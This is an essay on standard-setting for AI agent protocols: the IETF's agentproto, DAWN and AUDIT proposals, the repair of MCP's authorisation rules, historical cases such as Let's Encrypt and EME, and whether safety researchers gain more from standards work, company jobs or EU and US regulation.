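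Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". The critics also disagreed with each other about the remedy. According to the IETF minutes, Ted Hardie wanted to write the framework first, as a description of how context passes between companies. Stephen Farrell thought it might be best to drop the framework. Brian Trammell wanted to find the smallest set of functions that agents need and existing programs lack. The votes were not binding, and the chairs moved the discussion to the mailing list.

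The proposal also had to keep up with changes in the protocols it was meant to serve. Its main idea was a shared session layer beneath MCP and A2A, but Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat that MCP was about to drop its own sessions, which it did five days later. Gerber acknowledged that the two projects might mean different things by "session", and Jonathan Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Rosenberg may be right, but anyone who had drafted text around MCP's sessions that spring would have had to start again.

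The proposal for discovery, or how a program finds an agent and learns how to reach it, moved faster. Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) had its session on 21 July, and the IESG took comments on a draft charter until 31 August. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is dated 22 October, and DAWN is now an active working group. The charter lists agentproto among the working groups DAWN will coordinate with, which suggests that agentproto had also been chartered by then, or that the IESG expected it to be.

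DAWN probably got through quickly because it attempts so little. It covers finding the agents in a shop, in an employer's systems or at an organisation the user already deals with. It excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. In the chat recorded in the IETF (2026) minutes of the July session, Eric Rescorla complained that the group would solve a really easy problem and had "no plan to solve anything difficult". Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, saw this narrow scope as a strength because it left identity and authorisation to other groups.

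Even for the easy problem, a standard is very unlikely to be published before 2028. Under the milestones in the IETF draft charter, the group was to send its protocol to the IESG in December 2027, and review and editing come after that.

The auditing proposal, AUDIT, has had the slowest start of the three. Kuehlewind (2026) announced it on 19 May in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Kühlewind requested a session three days later and revised the request twice within a week, but the IETF declined it on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz updated their draft in September, and the session, scheduled for 90 minutes, took place in San Francisco in November. The chairs barred presentations of technical solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the working group's scope and charter, which were still under discussion six months after the announcement.

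At the 2020 median time from first draft to RFC, a draft first posted in May 2026 would be published in about August 2029. That RFC would describe only an architecture. The proposed charter left changes to HTTP, OAuth or token formats to separate documents, which could take longer.

Some provisions can move faster because an existing working group can adopt a draft without a new charter. Eckel, commenting on DAWN in the IETF (2026) ballot record, mentions that WIMSE, a group on the identity of software services, was already adopting a draft on agent identity and authorisation in August. Taking a proposal about tokens to WIMSE or the OAuth group might save a year.

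### MCP's releases and Europe's missed deadline

MCP has moved much faster. It launched in November 2024, and its maintainers published new versions in March, June and November 2025 and in July 2026. Agentproto's supporters took a year to get from their first side meeting to a vote. MCP's maintainers published one new version during that year and another five days after the vote.

However, the gaps between versions have grown from about three months to five and then eight, and MCP's maintainers have adopted some habits of the formal bodies. In August they chartered a working group on agents, whose charter requires prototypes and feedback from implementers before a new feature can advance (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One of the group's aims is to move the feature for long-running tasks from an optional extension into the core protocol. A safety provision that took the same path would first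 have to be shown to work as an extension, which might take a year or more even if nobody opposed it.

The European Union's experience shows that a legal deadline does not necessarily make a standards body faster. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025, but JTC 21, the European committee writing them, missed that date. The act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, which would have left companies little or no time to work with the finished standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those requirements until no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

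JTC 21 had a government mandate, a list of required documents and an industry that needed the results, and AUDIT has none of these. Delays at JTC 21 gave the Commission a reason to postpone legal duties, but companies will keep deploying agents even if the IETF hasn't agreed how to audit them.

### What the forecasts measure

Whether 2029 is too late depends on T, the number of years during which the provision can still affect outcomes. People often set T using evidence like two surveys from 2026, which seem to support opposite conclusions.

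Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reported that 91% of the company's staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may gain financially if it succeeds, so their answers are better evidence of what insiders believe than of what will happen.

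The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a much harder milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in 2047. Both groups were told to assume that it would happen this century, so their dates exclude the possibility that it happens later or never.

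These answers are compatible because a system could make a great discovery in chemistry decades before AI outperforms the best lawyers, managers and teachers at everything they do. The survey results also can't be meaningfully subtracted, because one is the share of people who expect something by a fixed date and the other is a median date.

Neither survey included a question about when it will be too late for a technical rule to help. To get a value of T from either survey, a person has to add a view about what its milestone would lead to. Someone who thinks AI capable of Nobel-level work would soon speed up AI research itself, settling the outcome within months, might set T at 4. Someone who thinks people keep meaningful control until AI can replace them in nearly all office work might set it at 21. A third person could reasonably think revocation will matter most after either milestone,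 when agents are doing more of the work, and set T higher still.

The table applies these values to the revocation rule and keeps the other numbers from the earlier example. It compares an industry specification that takes effect in one year with a formal standard that comes out in 2029 and takes another year to reach users.

| When outcomes are settled | T | V with a delay of 1 year | V with a delay of 4 years |
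|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 4 | 0.09 | 0 |
| End of 2032 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| End of 2047 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the last row the delay has no effect, because the rule lasts five years either way and all five fall before the deadline. This makes the slow route look slightly better than it is, since it leaves out the possibility that a company builds something worse in the meantime.

A formal standard may also last longer. If it lasted ten years and the industry specification five, the formal standard would be worth more only if T were above 9, meaning outcomes would still have to be undecided after 2035. So someone can accept everything this section says about the IETF's slowness and still prefer a formal standard, provided they expect advanced AI to arrive late or its effects to unfold slowly.

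### Whether a standard in 2029 would come too late

A standard can also come too late because developers have already settled on something else, and this can happen even if transformative AI is decades away. At the agentproto session, Santosh Pallagatti observed that MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild on a new IETF layer. Farrell doubted that the world would pay attention. As in Arthur's model, the later a formal standard arrives, the more it must offer developers to get them to switch.

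People who favour formal standards can answer that developers often implement a draft long before a standards body approves it. Firefox and Chrome both supported WebAuthn by the end of May 2018, about nine months before it became a Recommendation. If agent developers did the same, the delay might fall from four years to two, and the rule would have some value even to someone who sets T at 4.

Whether standards bodies move fast enough depends on what an early adopter gains from a draft. A website could offer WebAuthn to its own users as soon as their browsers supported it. Similarly, an airline could start taking trace identifiers from signed tokens on its own, as long as the tokens contained them. But the first company to support revocation across several companies gains little until the others follow. Only 42 people at the agentproto session said they would implement its protocols, so early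 adoption is far from assured. Software built on an early draft may also make the draft's mistakes harder to correct.

A second answer is to bypass the formal bodies and work on industry specifications, which can change within months. This is the strongest answer for someone who expects the decisive years to end around 2030, and it is the only route in the table that keeps most of the rule's value. It is weaker for provisions that every company must adopt. MCP's maintainers can publish an extension quickly, but they cannot make a payment company support it. Under longer forecasts, speed matters less, and it becomes a bigger concern that a later version could easily weaken the provision.

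Finally, slow bodies may do useful work by standardizing what faster ones have already tried. At the July session Farrell suggested that the IETF wait for others to produce a proof of concept and then decide which gaps to fill. Weiqiang Cheng instead wanted a working group soon enough to keep pace with outside communities. QUIC, a protocol that speeds up web connections, is a good precedent for Farrell's approach. Google designed QUIC and was using it by 2013. An IETF working group took it up in 2016 and published the standard in May 2021, after replacing Google's own encryption scheme with TLS, which already protected most of the web. The group took almost five years, but Google's version was in use throughout.

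QUIC's working group was free to redesign what Google gave it, but other groups are not. The IETF chartered a group on Domain Connect, an industry specification for setting up web addresses, on 30 September 2025, according to the Internet Society's *New Working Groups*. Its specification was due at the IESG nine months later, while DAWN's plan allows fourteen months. The group could aim for nine months because its charter, quoted in the IETF announcement, rules out new features unless the IESG approves a new charter.

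If the IETF eventually standardised MCP or A2A on the same terms, the existing provisions would become more durable, but a revocation rule missing from the industry version would be out of scope. A safety researcher who counted on the formal process to add the rule would wait years in vain. The researcher would have to get it into the industry version first, or argue for a broader charter before the group formed. There is time to try both if a forecast leaves twenty years, but if it leaves only four, the formal standard would arrive too late to be worth much, whatever its charter allowed.

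## How much outsiders change when companies do most of the work

A safety researcher who wants a revocation rule in an industry specification or a working group's charter has to persuade people who mostly work for large companies. The researcher cannot offer to ship the feature or threaten to withhold it. How often people in that position succeed determines p1 − p0, which is how much an added person raises the chance that the rule is included.

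### Ways to influence a text

The most direct way for an outsider to influence a standard is to draft it. A group given a draft mostly discusses what the draft contains, so the first author has a large say in which questions the others answer. Editors have some of the same power because they turn the group's decisions into wording. In an IETF document, for example, "must" makes a feature a requirement, while "should" lets a developer leave it out for a good reason. Chairs decide which drafts get time at meetings and when the group has reached rough consensus.

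Reviewers can change a design without writing any of it. While the IETF was developing TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption that protects most of the web, academics at Oxford and Royal Holloway built a mathematical model of a draft. They found that a proposed addition would have let an attacker impersonate a user, and the IETF changed the design. The academics had no power over browser companies, but those companies didn't want the flaw either.

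One person with a sound technical objection can also hold up an IETF draft until the group answers it, because chairs are supposed to weigh objections by their content, not by the number of people who make them. The group does not have to agree with the objector, though, and it can set aside an objection to a draft's purpose more easily than one that identifies a flaw.

Programmers can also contribute by writing implementations. APNIC Labs' *Running Code* describes an IETF working group that wanted independently developed implementations of a draft before sending it for publication. A volunteer who writes one removes an obstacle to publication and usually finds out where the text is ambiguous. Test suites matter too, because developers tend to build what the tests check. For example, a test could send a cancelled token to a payment service and record whether the service refuses it. The results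 would show which companies had actually implemented revocation.

People can also apply public pressure from outside the group, by making customers or governments care about the result.

### Companies decide what ships

All of these methods affect a standard's text, but companies decide whether anyone uses it. The early history of web cookies illustrates this. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, such as an advertiser, which can then follow the visitor from site to site. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (2001) credits the IETF with quickly recognising the privacy flaws in these cookies. Under the IETF's first cookie standard, published in February 1997, browsers were to refuse third-party cookies by default.

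Netscape and Microsoft, which made nearly all the browsers people used, kept accepting third-party cookies despite the IETF's 1997 rule against them. In 2011 the IETF published a new standard that largely described what browsers already did. Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in 2020. Privacy advocates had got the rule they wanted into the original standard, but it had little effect for most of those 23 years.

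Companies can also limit a protocol after they have adopted it. The AI Disclosures Project's *Protocols and Power* (2025) points out that MCP can reach only the data and functions that a service's owner chooses to expose. Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion restricted access for Glean, a company that searches across workplace software, while launching competing products.

The same power could help a safety researcher. If one large payment company refused to deal with agents whose tokens it could not cancel, developers would have to support cancellation even if the specification did not require it. Persuading that company might therefore achieve more than persuading a working group.

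### Who gets a draft adopted at the IETF

The IETF's drafts and emails are public, so researchers can study which proposals succeed. In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts working groups had adopted. The groups had adopted 17% of them. The researchers mapped who replied to whom in two decades of emails and measured how central each author was in that network.

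A model using only information about drafts' authors and their communications ranked a random adopted draft above a random unadopted one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Drafts with well-connected authors were more likely to be adopted, as were those with authors from Cisco, AT&T and Juniper, while drafts with an author from China Mobile were less likely to be. But each effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the centrality of a draft's best-connected author was associated with about 18% higher odds of adoption, which would raise a 17% chance to 19.5%.

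The number of emails authors had sent and the number of mailing lists they had joined were both more informative than the number of drafts they had already submitted, which predicted nothing by itself. This suggests a newcomer should spend time on other people's drafts before submitting one, although experienced participants may simply write better drafts. Joining the best-connected tenth of participants takes years, and took longer in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Becoming a chair is not a faster route, since 87.5% of new chairs were already in the best-connected fifth the year before.

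*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) uses a clerical shortcut at the IETF to help separate the effect of an author's reputation from that of the draft's quality. When the IETF's clerks were busy, they sometimes shortened the list of authors to "et al." in the emails announcing new drafts, though the missing names were still on the draft's first page. The paper compares drafts from 2000 to 2003 in which this hid a working group chair's name with those in which it hid only less prominent names.

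Simcoe and Waguespack looked at 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative, about 7% of which became RFCs. Drafts that visibly listed a chair among their authors were ten percentage points more likely to be published. When the announcement hid the chair's name, 6.6 of those ten points disappeared, so about two-thirds of the advantage came from people seeing the name. This estimate depends on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair. When the researchers also counted the RFCs that authors had previously published, that count explained the effect better than being a chair did.

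This is probably because prominent names attract attention. Drafts with a prominent name in the announcement came up on more mailing lists. Among 1,326 drafts that working groups had already adopted, 47% became RFCs, and hiding a name had no measurable effect. So the main risk for unknown authors may be that nobody reads their drafts. A safety researcher could avoid this by writing with an established participant or by improving a draft that a group has already adopted.

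An adopted draft is still a long way from being used. McQuistin and colleagues examined 155 published RFCs to see which ones companies had deployed. They found no statistically significant difference in deployment for RFCs with authors from Cisco, Huawei or Ericsson, or for those with academic or consultant authors, although a difference could easily go undetected in a sample that small. RFCs that replaced an older one were more likely to succeed, as were those with no established rival. Those with a very broad scope were more likely to fail, which is discouraging for a revocation rule that every company in a chain has to adopt.

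None of these studies looks separately at participants without commercial backing. *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (Perkins, 2024) lists the impact of non-commercial participants as a topic for future research. For now, the best evidence about them comes from individual cases, which require estimating what would have happened if they had not taken part.

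### The repair of MCP's authorisation rules

MCP got its first authorisation rules in March 2025, and identity specialists started criticising them almost at once.

The rules were based on OAuth, which divides the work between two roles. An authorisation server signs the user in, asks for approval and issues a token. A resource server holds the data and checks the token. One company can run both, but many leave the authorisation server to a specialist. Under the March rules, an application looked for sign-in instructions at the MCP server's own address, so whoever built an MCP server in effect had to build an authorisation server too. den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* criticised the rules for making developers write security software from scratch when most were not security experts.

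On 3 April, Parecki (2025) proposed in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that each MCP server publish a short file identifying the authorisation server it used. Aaron Parecki is director of identity standards at Okta, which sells sign-in software to companies, and edits specifications in the IETF's OAuth group. Work on a format for such a file had begun in 2016, but the OAuth group did not adopt it until 2023, after Parecki had explained the need for it at an IETF meeting. The IETF published the format as RFC 9728 less than three weeks after his post.

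Den Delimarsky, then at Microsoft, worked with several identity and security specialists to turn the criticism into proposed text. On his blog, den.dev, he describes this as a joint effort with Microsoft's developer and security divisions and thanks people at Anthropic, especially David Soria Parra, for their feedback. Two complaints about the March rules were already open in MCP's public repository, so other people had noticed the problem.

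The revised rules came out on 18 June, 76 days after Parecki's post. They adopted RFC 9728 and added a requirement that an application name the server it wanted a token for, to stop a dishonest server from using a token meant for itself elsewhere. Parecki (2025) thanked nine people for the changes and apologised to anyone he had forgotten, because the discussion threads had been "extremely long".

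The November version changed how applications identify themselves. An agent may encounter thousands of MCP servers, and its developer cannot sign up with each one beforehand. MCP had relied on dynamic registration, in which the application signs itself up automatically. This left authorisation servers with ever-growing lists of abandoned registrations and a public sign-up point that attackers could abuse. As late as 8 November, however, Willison (2025) published a passage suggesting that dynamic registration might be the most important advance in the specification.

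Under the new default, the application gives a web address it controls, and the authorisation server looks up the application's name and details there. The method came from an IETF draft, *Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2025), which the OAuth group had adopted in October after about a year of discussion. Microsoft's code editor supported the method before MCP's specification did.

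The other big change in November was an optional extension for employers. Previously, a worker could connect an AI application to a tool such as Asana without the connection showing up in the employer's central sign-in system. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes how the extension sends the application to that system first. If company policy allows the connection, the system issues a temporary credential that the application exchanges for a token. An administrator can then cut off AI access to a tool in one place.

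Paying customers would almost certainly have forced most of these changes. Parecki called dynamic registration a massive barrier to companies adopting MCP, and wrote that IT administrators hated the unmanaged connections. Anthropic and Microsoft wanted those companies as customers. Okta also had a reason to help, since it sells the kind of central sign-in system the extension relies on. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six more refinements in the July 2026 version and notes that identity specialists had known the concepts behind all of them for years.

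The specialists probably made the repair faster and better. If they brought it forward by six months, users gained half a year of extra protection. The added person in the worked example contributes 0.2 years of expected use (0.05 × 4), so speeding up a change that is coming anyway can be worth more than a small chance of a lasting one. The specialists also steered MCP towards designs that other software already used. Model Context Protocol lists five OAuth documents as the basis of the November rules, and Parecki co-wrote three of them.

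Parecki and Delimarsky were outsiders only in that they did not work for Anthropic. Both had the backing of large employers, and Parecki had worked on OAuth for more than a decade. Delimarsky has since become one of MCP's two lead maintainers, which shows that the project promotes outside contributors. His promotion is much weaker evidence about what a safety researcher without a product could do.

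The employer extension also shows the limits of commercial demand. It lets companies revoke an application's access, although a token that the application already holds may keep working until it expires. Customers paid for this kind of revocation inside a company, so a safety researcher who asked for it would have added little. The traveller in Chicago has no IT administrator, and no single sign-in system covers the airline, the hotel and the restaurant-booking agent. Revocation between companies is still missing because no comparably large customer is demanding it.

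### Let's Encrypt

The best example of a non-profit changing a protocol is Let's Encrypt. To offer an encrypted connection, a website needs a certificate, which lets browsers confirm they have reached the right site. In the early 2010s, getting one usually meant paying a company, proving control of the site by email, installing the certificate by hand and repeating all this when it expired, so many small sites went without encryption.

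In 2013, two Mozilla employees, a University of Michigan professor and a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, founded a non-profit to make certificates free and automatic. They designed a protocol called ACME, in which a program on the website's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, which the program puts at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it issues the certificate. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

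Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. The IETF did not publish ACME as a standard until March 2019, by which time the service had issued hundreds of millions of certificates. Because the service came first, website owners could benefit from ACME without waiting for any established certificate company to support it. The standard later made it easier for other companies to offer the same service.

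The IETF's review was also useful. In August 2015 Andrew Ayer, who ran a small certificate business, emailed the working group's mailing list about a flaw that could have let an attacker obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Let's Encrypt fixed it before opening to the public. A safety researcher who reports the gap in the auditing draft would be doing similar work.

Encryption would have spread without Let's Encrypt, but probably more slowly. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and Cloudflare was already giving its customers free certificates, as Amazon did from 2016. But these free certificates mostly tied a website to one company's services, and the companies that sold certificates had little reason to give them away to everyone. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% at the end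 of 2015 to 81% in February 2020. Let's Encrypt does not account for the whole increase, since browsers were also starting to label unencrypted sites as "not secure".

Let's Encrypt also had powerful backers. Mozilla made a major browser, Cisco and Akamai were early sponsors, and IdenTrust, an established certificate company, vouched for Let's Encrypt so that existing browsers would trust it. By February 2020, Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and roughly $3.35 million a year. A group could do the same for revocation by running a free service where companies check whether an agent's authority is still valid. That would need a staff and years of funding, which is far more than one researcher would need to attend meetings.

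### Mass surveillance and copy protection

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. At the IETF's meeting that November, participants agreed overwhelmingly that such monitoring was an attack on the internet. RFC 7258, published in May 2014, made this official policy and asked designers to make mass monitoring harder where possible. Stephen Farrell, an academic at Trinity College Dublin and then an IETF area director for security, co-wrote it.

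The policy affected TLS 1.3, published in 2018, which hides more of the opening exchange between a browser and a website. TLS 1.3 also dropped a method that allowed anyone who obtained a website's private key to decrypt traffic they had recorded earlier. Representatives of banks asked the working group to keep that method because banks used it to inspect their own networks, but the group refused. Supporters of inspection then went to ETSI, a European standards body, which published a variant that allowed it.

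Farrell and his colleagues turned public alarm over Snowden's disclosures into a rule within a year. A less prepared group might have missed the chance, but they would probably have achieved much less without Snowden. Google and other companies were also encrypting more of their own traffic, partly because their customers had become worried.

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) had the opposite outcome. EME is a W3C specification that lets a web page play copy-protected video through a component in the browser. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012. EFF joined the W3C the next year to oppose it, and later offered a compromise in which members would promise not to sue security researchers under copy-protection law for examining these components.

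The W3C approved EME in 2017 without that promise. EFF appealed, and the member organisations voted 108 to 57 for publication, with 20 abstaining. EFF resigned from the W3C on the day the standard came out. Browsers had been shipping EME since 2013, so they might have kept it even if EFF had won the vote.

EFF was asking companies to give up a legal power that film studios valued. It had no alternative way to play films, and few viewers were angry enough to switch browsers. Let's Encrypt offered browser makers something they wanted and had a working service to show them. The privacy advocates at the IETF had Snowden's disclosures to support their case. In these three cases, no group without market power defeated companies that were united against it.

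Revocation between companies is a middle case. An airline would like to avoid disputes over unwanted tickets, but it would have to pay for changes that partly protect other people. A researcher could improve the odds of adoption by building software that demonstrates revocation across three or four services. A scandal involving an agent that people could not stop might also help. The Medicare breach was a shock, but revocation would not have prevented it, so it is a poor argument for the rule.

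These cases are famous because something dramatic happened. Most attempts to change a specification leave behind only a few emails, so the famous cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often attempts succeed.

### What safety groups can show

Safety groups have clear evidence that they took part in standards work, but much less evidence that they changed the result. The strongest evidence of influence comes from NIST's AI risk management framework, published in January 2023. Tony Barrett and colleagues had urged NIST to cover catastrophic risks. The final text says that where such risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks.

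A safety researcher would hope to see this sentence in NIST's framework, and Barrett's group may have helped put it there. But NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, and its own staff may have wanted the sentence anyway. The framework is also voluntary, so to show that the sentence had prevented harm, someone would have to find a company that stopped or delayed a system because of it.

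It is even harder to judge what safety groups have achieved in JTC 21, the European committee. SaferAI and AI Standards Lab have both contributed, but the committee's working drafts and discussions are not public in the way the IETF's are, so outsiders cannot compare successive drafts to see whose wording survived.

Participants in a committee like this have one advantage they lack in MCP. If the experts cannot agree on how to verify that a certain kind of system is safe, the standard can provide no way for that system to comply. Disagreement then leads to more caution, at least in principle, whereas in a protocol it usually means that companies keep shipping what they have. The advantage is limited because the AI Act gives companies other ways to show that they comply with it.

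Safety groups have fewer results in agent protocols because they have mostly worked elsewhere. This makes p1 − p0 uncertain, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the difference is zero.

### Whether taking part lends legitimacy

Some people worry that a safety researcher who joins a standards group and changes nothing could still make the group's specification look better. A company could say it had consulted safety experts, and a government official might then look less closely at the specification. With EME, for example, EFF used every procedure available to a member, so the W3C could present its decision as the outcome of a process that had heard the objections. EFF's resignation made clear that it did not accept the outcome.

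The danger is greatest when the standard has legal effect and the safety organisation is well known. Once the Commission has formally recognised a JTC 21 standard, a company that follows it can be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act. Regulators might find it harder to reject a weak standard if a respected safety group had helped to write it. AAIF also publishes a list of its member organisations, and readers could easily take a safety group's name there as approval of MCP.

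Defenders of participation reply that these standards would lose little legitimacy if critics stayed away. MCP spread across the major AI platforms without visible endorsement from independent safety groups. Critics who stay away also leave no objections on the record, so a company can later say that nobody raised the problem. At the IETF, people take part as individuals and their emails remain public, so a researcher can object to a draft without appearing to endorse it.

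This reply is convincing for a person who reviews drafts on a public mailing list, but weaker for an organisation that pays for membership or lets a committee use its name. Such an organisation could reduce the risk by publishing, at the start, its requests and the result that would make it leave. For example, it could say it would withdraw its name from the auditing draft if an agent could still swap its trace identifier.

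## How standards work compares with work in AI companies, on regulation and on alignment

Someone who could spend next year working on agent standards, such as those for trace identifiers, could instead take a job at an AI company, work on regulation, or do alignment research. In the worked example, the best alternative was worth 0.1 units a year, but that number was invented. Advocates of each alternative think it is worth much more than standards work.

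### A job at an AI company

A few companies set the defaults for most agents, including how much an agent can spend without asking. Some of them also employ people who maintain the protocols. A safety employee who persuades one product team to change a default might see the change reach millions of users within weeks, without waiting for a working group to reach rough consensus.

Karnofsky made a broader version of this argument in 2023. He thought a company more careful than its rivals could develop good practices for them to copy, because copying something that works is much easier than inventing it. He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president. He also considered helping AI companies the riskiest of his four options, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's leaders will stay careful.

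The Medicare breach supports the case for company work, because OpenAI was able to cut similar research environments off from the live internet without anyone else's agreement. The dispute over MCP's local connections also supports it, because OX thought one change to Anthropic's developer kits would have protected every project built on them.

But Anthropic heard the argument for that change and rejected it. A safety employee would have had better access to the decision than OX did, though perhaps no more success. Commercial pressure can also affect what employees attempt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers for unflattering implications, and said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account about publications,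 and a company that blocks an embarrassing paper may still be willing to ship a spending limit that its customers want.

A single company's reach is also limited. If one company's software runs a quarter of all agents, a spending limit in that software covers only that quarter. If a task passes through three agents picked at random, all three will run that company's software only about 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). An employee can therefore do a lot for controls that work inside one product, but much less for revocation between companies.

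The added person also takes a job that somebody else would have filled. If the next applicant was nearly as good and equally concerned about safety, the company's products will turn out much the same.

Some people can combine company work with standards work. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) and heard that OpenAI was largely absent from formal standards-making. One suggested reason was that its products worked without international standards, so it had little incentive to learn the procedures. Agents give companies a stronger incentive, since an agent that cannot connect to other services is much less useful. OpenAI's AI standards lead and a Google DeepMind employee who works on standards both spoke on the AI standards panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*. A safety researcher in such a job could talk to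 both the product team and the working group, although the employer would decide which positions the researcher argued for.

### How European law gives standards force

A law can bind companies that would rather not take part. The EU's AI Act does this partly through standards.

The act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as logging and human oversight. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to work out the details, then publishes references in the EU's Official Journal to the standards it accepts. Regulators presume that a company following one of these "harmonised" standards meets the corresponding requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. The company must still obey the law, but it no longer has to justify its whole approach from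 scratch.

A sentence in a harmonised standard can therefore have far more force than the same sentence in an RFC. But the EU has so far published only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others were still in development that month.

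General-purpose models, including those behind most agents, fall under a separate chapter of the act, which the Commission's AI Office was due to begin enforcing on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. That risk is closer to what many safety researchers fear than a dispute over a plane ticket is. However, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models by October. The Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity. Someone who wants EU law to reduce the risk of losing control of AI might therefore achieve more at the AI Office than on JTC 21.

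The act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers and processes refunds usually has lighter duties under the act, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The agent booking the Lisbon trip would probably be in the lighter group, so even a complete set of standards for high-risk systems might not make anyone honour its cancellations.

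The law may require more of high-risk agents than any protocol does. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also discuss limiting an agent's privileges outside the model itself, as a narrow token does. But the standards may not cover these problems well. New research on attacks against agents came too late for the January 2026 draft standard on cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which the Future Society, a non-profit, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

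A safety researcher on the committee could try to fill those gaps, but outsiders have trouble even finding them because most drafts stay confidential until a late stage. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What American law requires of agents

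The United States has no equivalent system. Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), and no federal statute seems to set duties specifically for agents. A bipartisan draft bill from two House members would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

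States have passed their own AI laws in the meantime. In July 2026, Illinois enacted one modelled on bills in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it and New York's RAISE Act among restrictions on AI developers or deployers.

Other state laws restrict what a company may use AI to do. In September, California's governor signed a bill that bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). An employer who relies primarily on an automated system must have a person corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). In New York, a company whose companion chatbot behaves in prohibited ways with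 children could face damages or have to shut the chatbot down.

These laws cover some agents, but they do not seem to specify how an agent should prove its authority to another company, or how its user can withdraw that authority. In October 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* described agentic AI as only starting to emerge in state legislation. Anyone seeking a state law on revocation would have little existing legislation to build on and might face federal opposition. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a presidential executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although it was unclear whether such an order could override them.

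A legal duty might still be worth pursuing. Suppose a law made wide use of the revocation rule almost certain, raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.9, and took no longer than the standard. A person working on that law would need to raise its chance of passing by only about 1.7 percentage points to match the 0.12 units in the worked example. That could be realistic for an experienced legislative aide who already has a sponsor for the bill, but it seems optimistic for most newcomers.

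### Why regulators borrow standards

A legislature that wanted to let people cancel an agent's authority would have to define cancellation. Roberts and Ziosi note that governments often refer to existing standards in their laws to use standards bodies' expertise and avoid writing complex specifications themselves. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions. Someone who gets a cancellation rule into a specification now might therefore be writing part of a future law.

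Mueller and Yoo (2026) go further in *Taking Standards Seriously*, arguing that voluntary standards from open consensus processes are the most promising "second-best" form of AI governance, since practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. This argument is more convincing for some standards than for others. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies readily agree on standards that make their products work together, but usually need pressure from laws, customers or public opinion before they adopt standards that protect outsiders. Revocation between companies mostly protects outsiders, even though it would appear in a document about making products work together.

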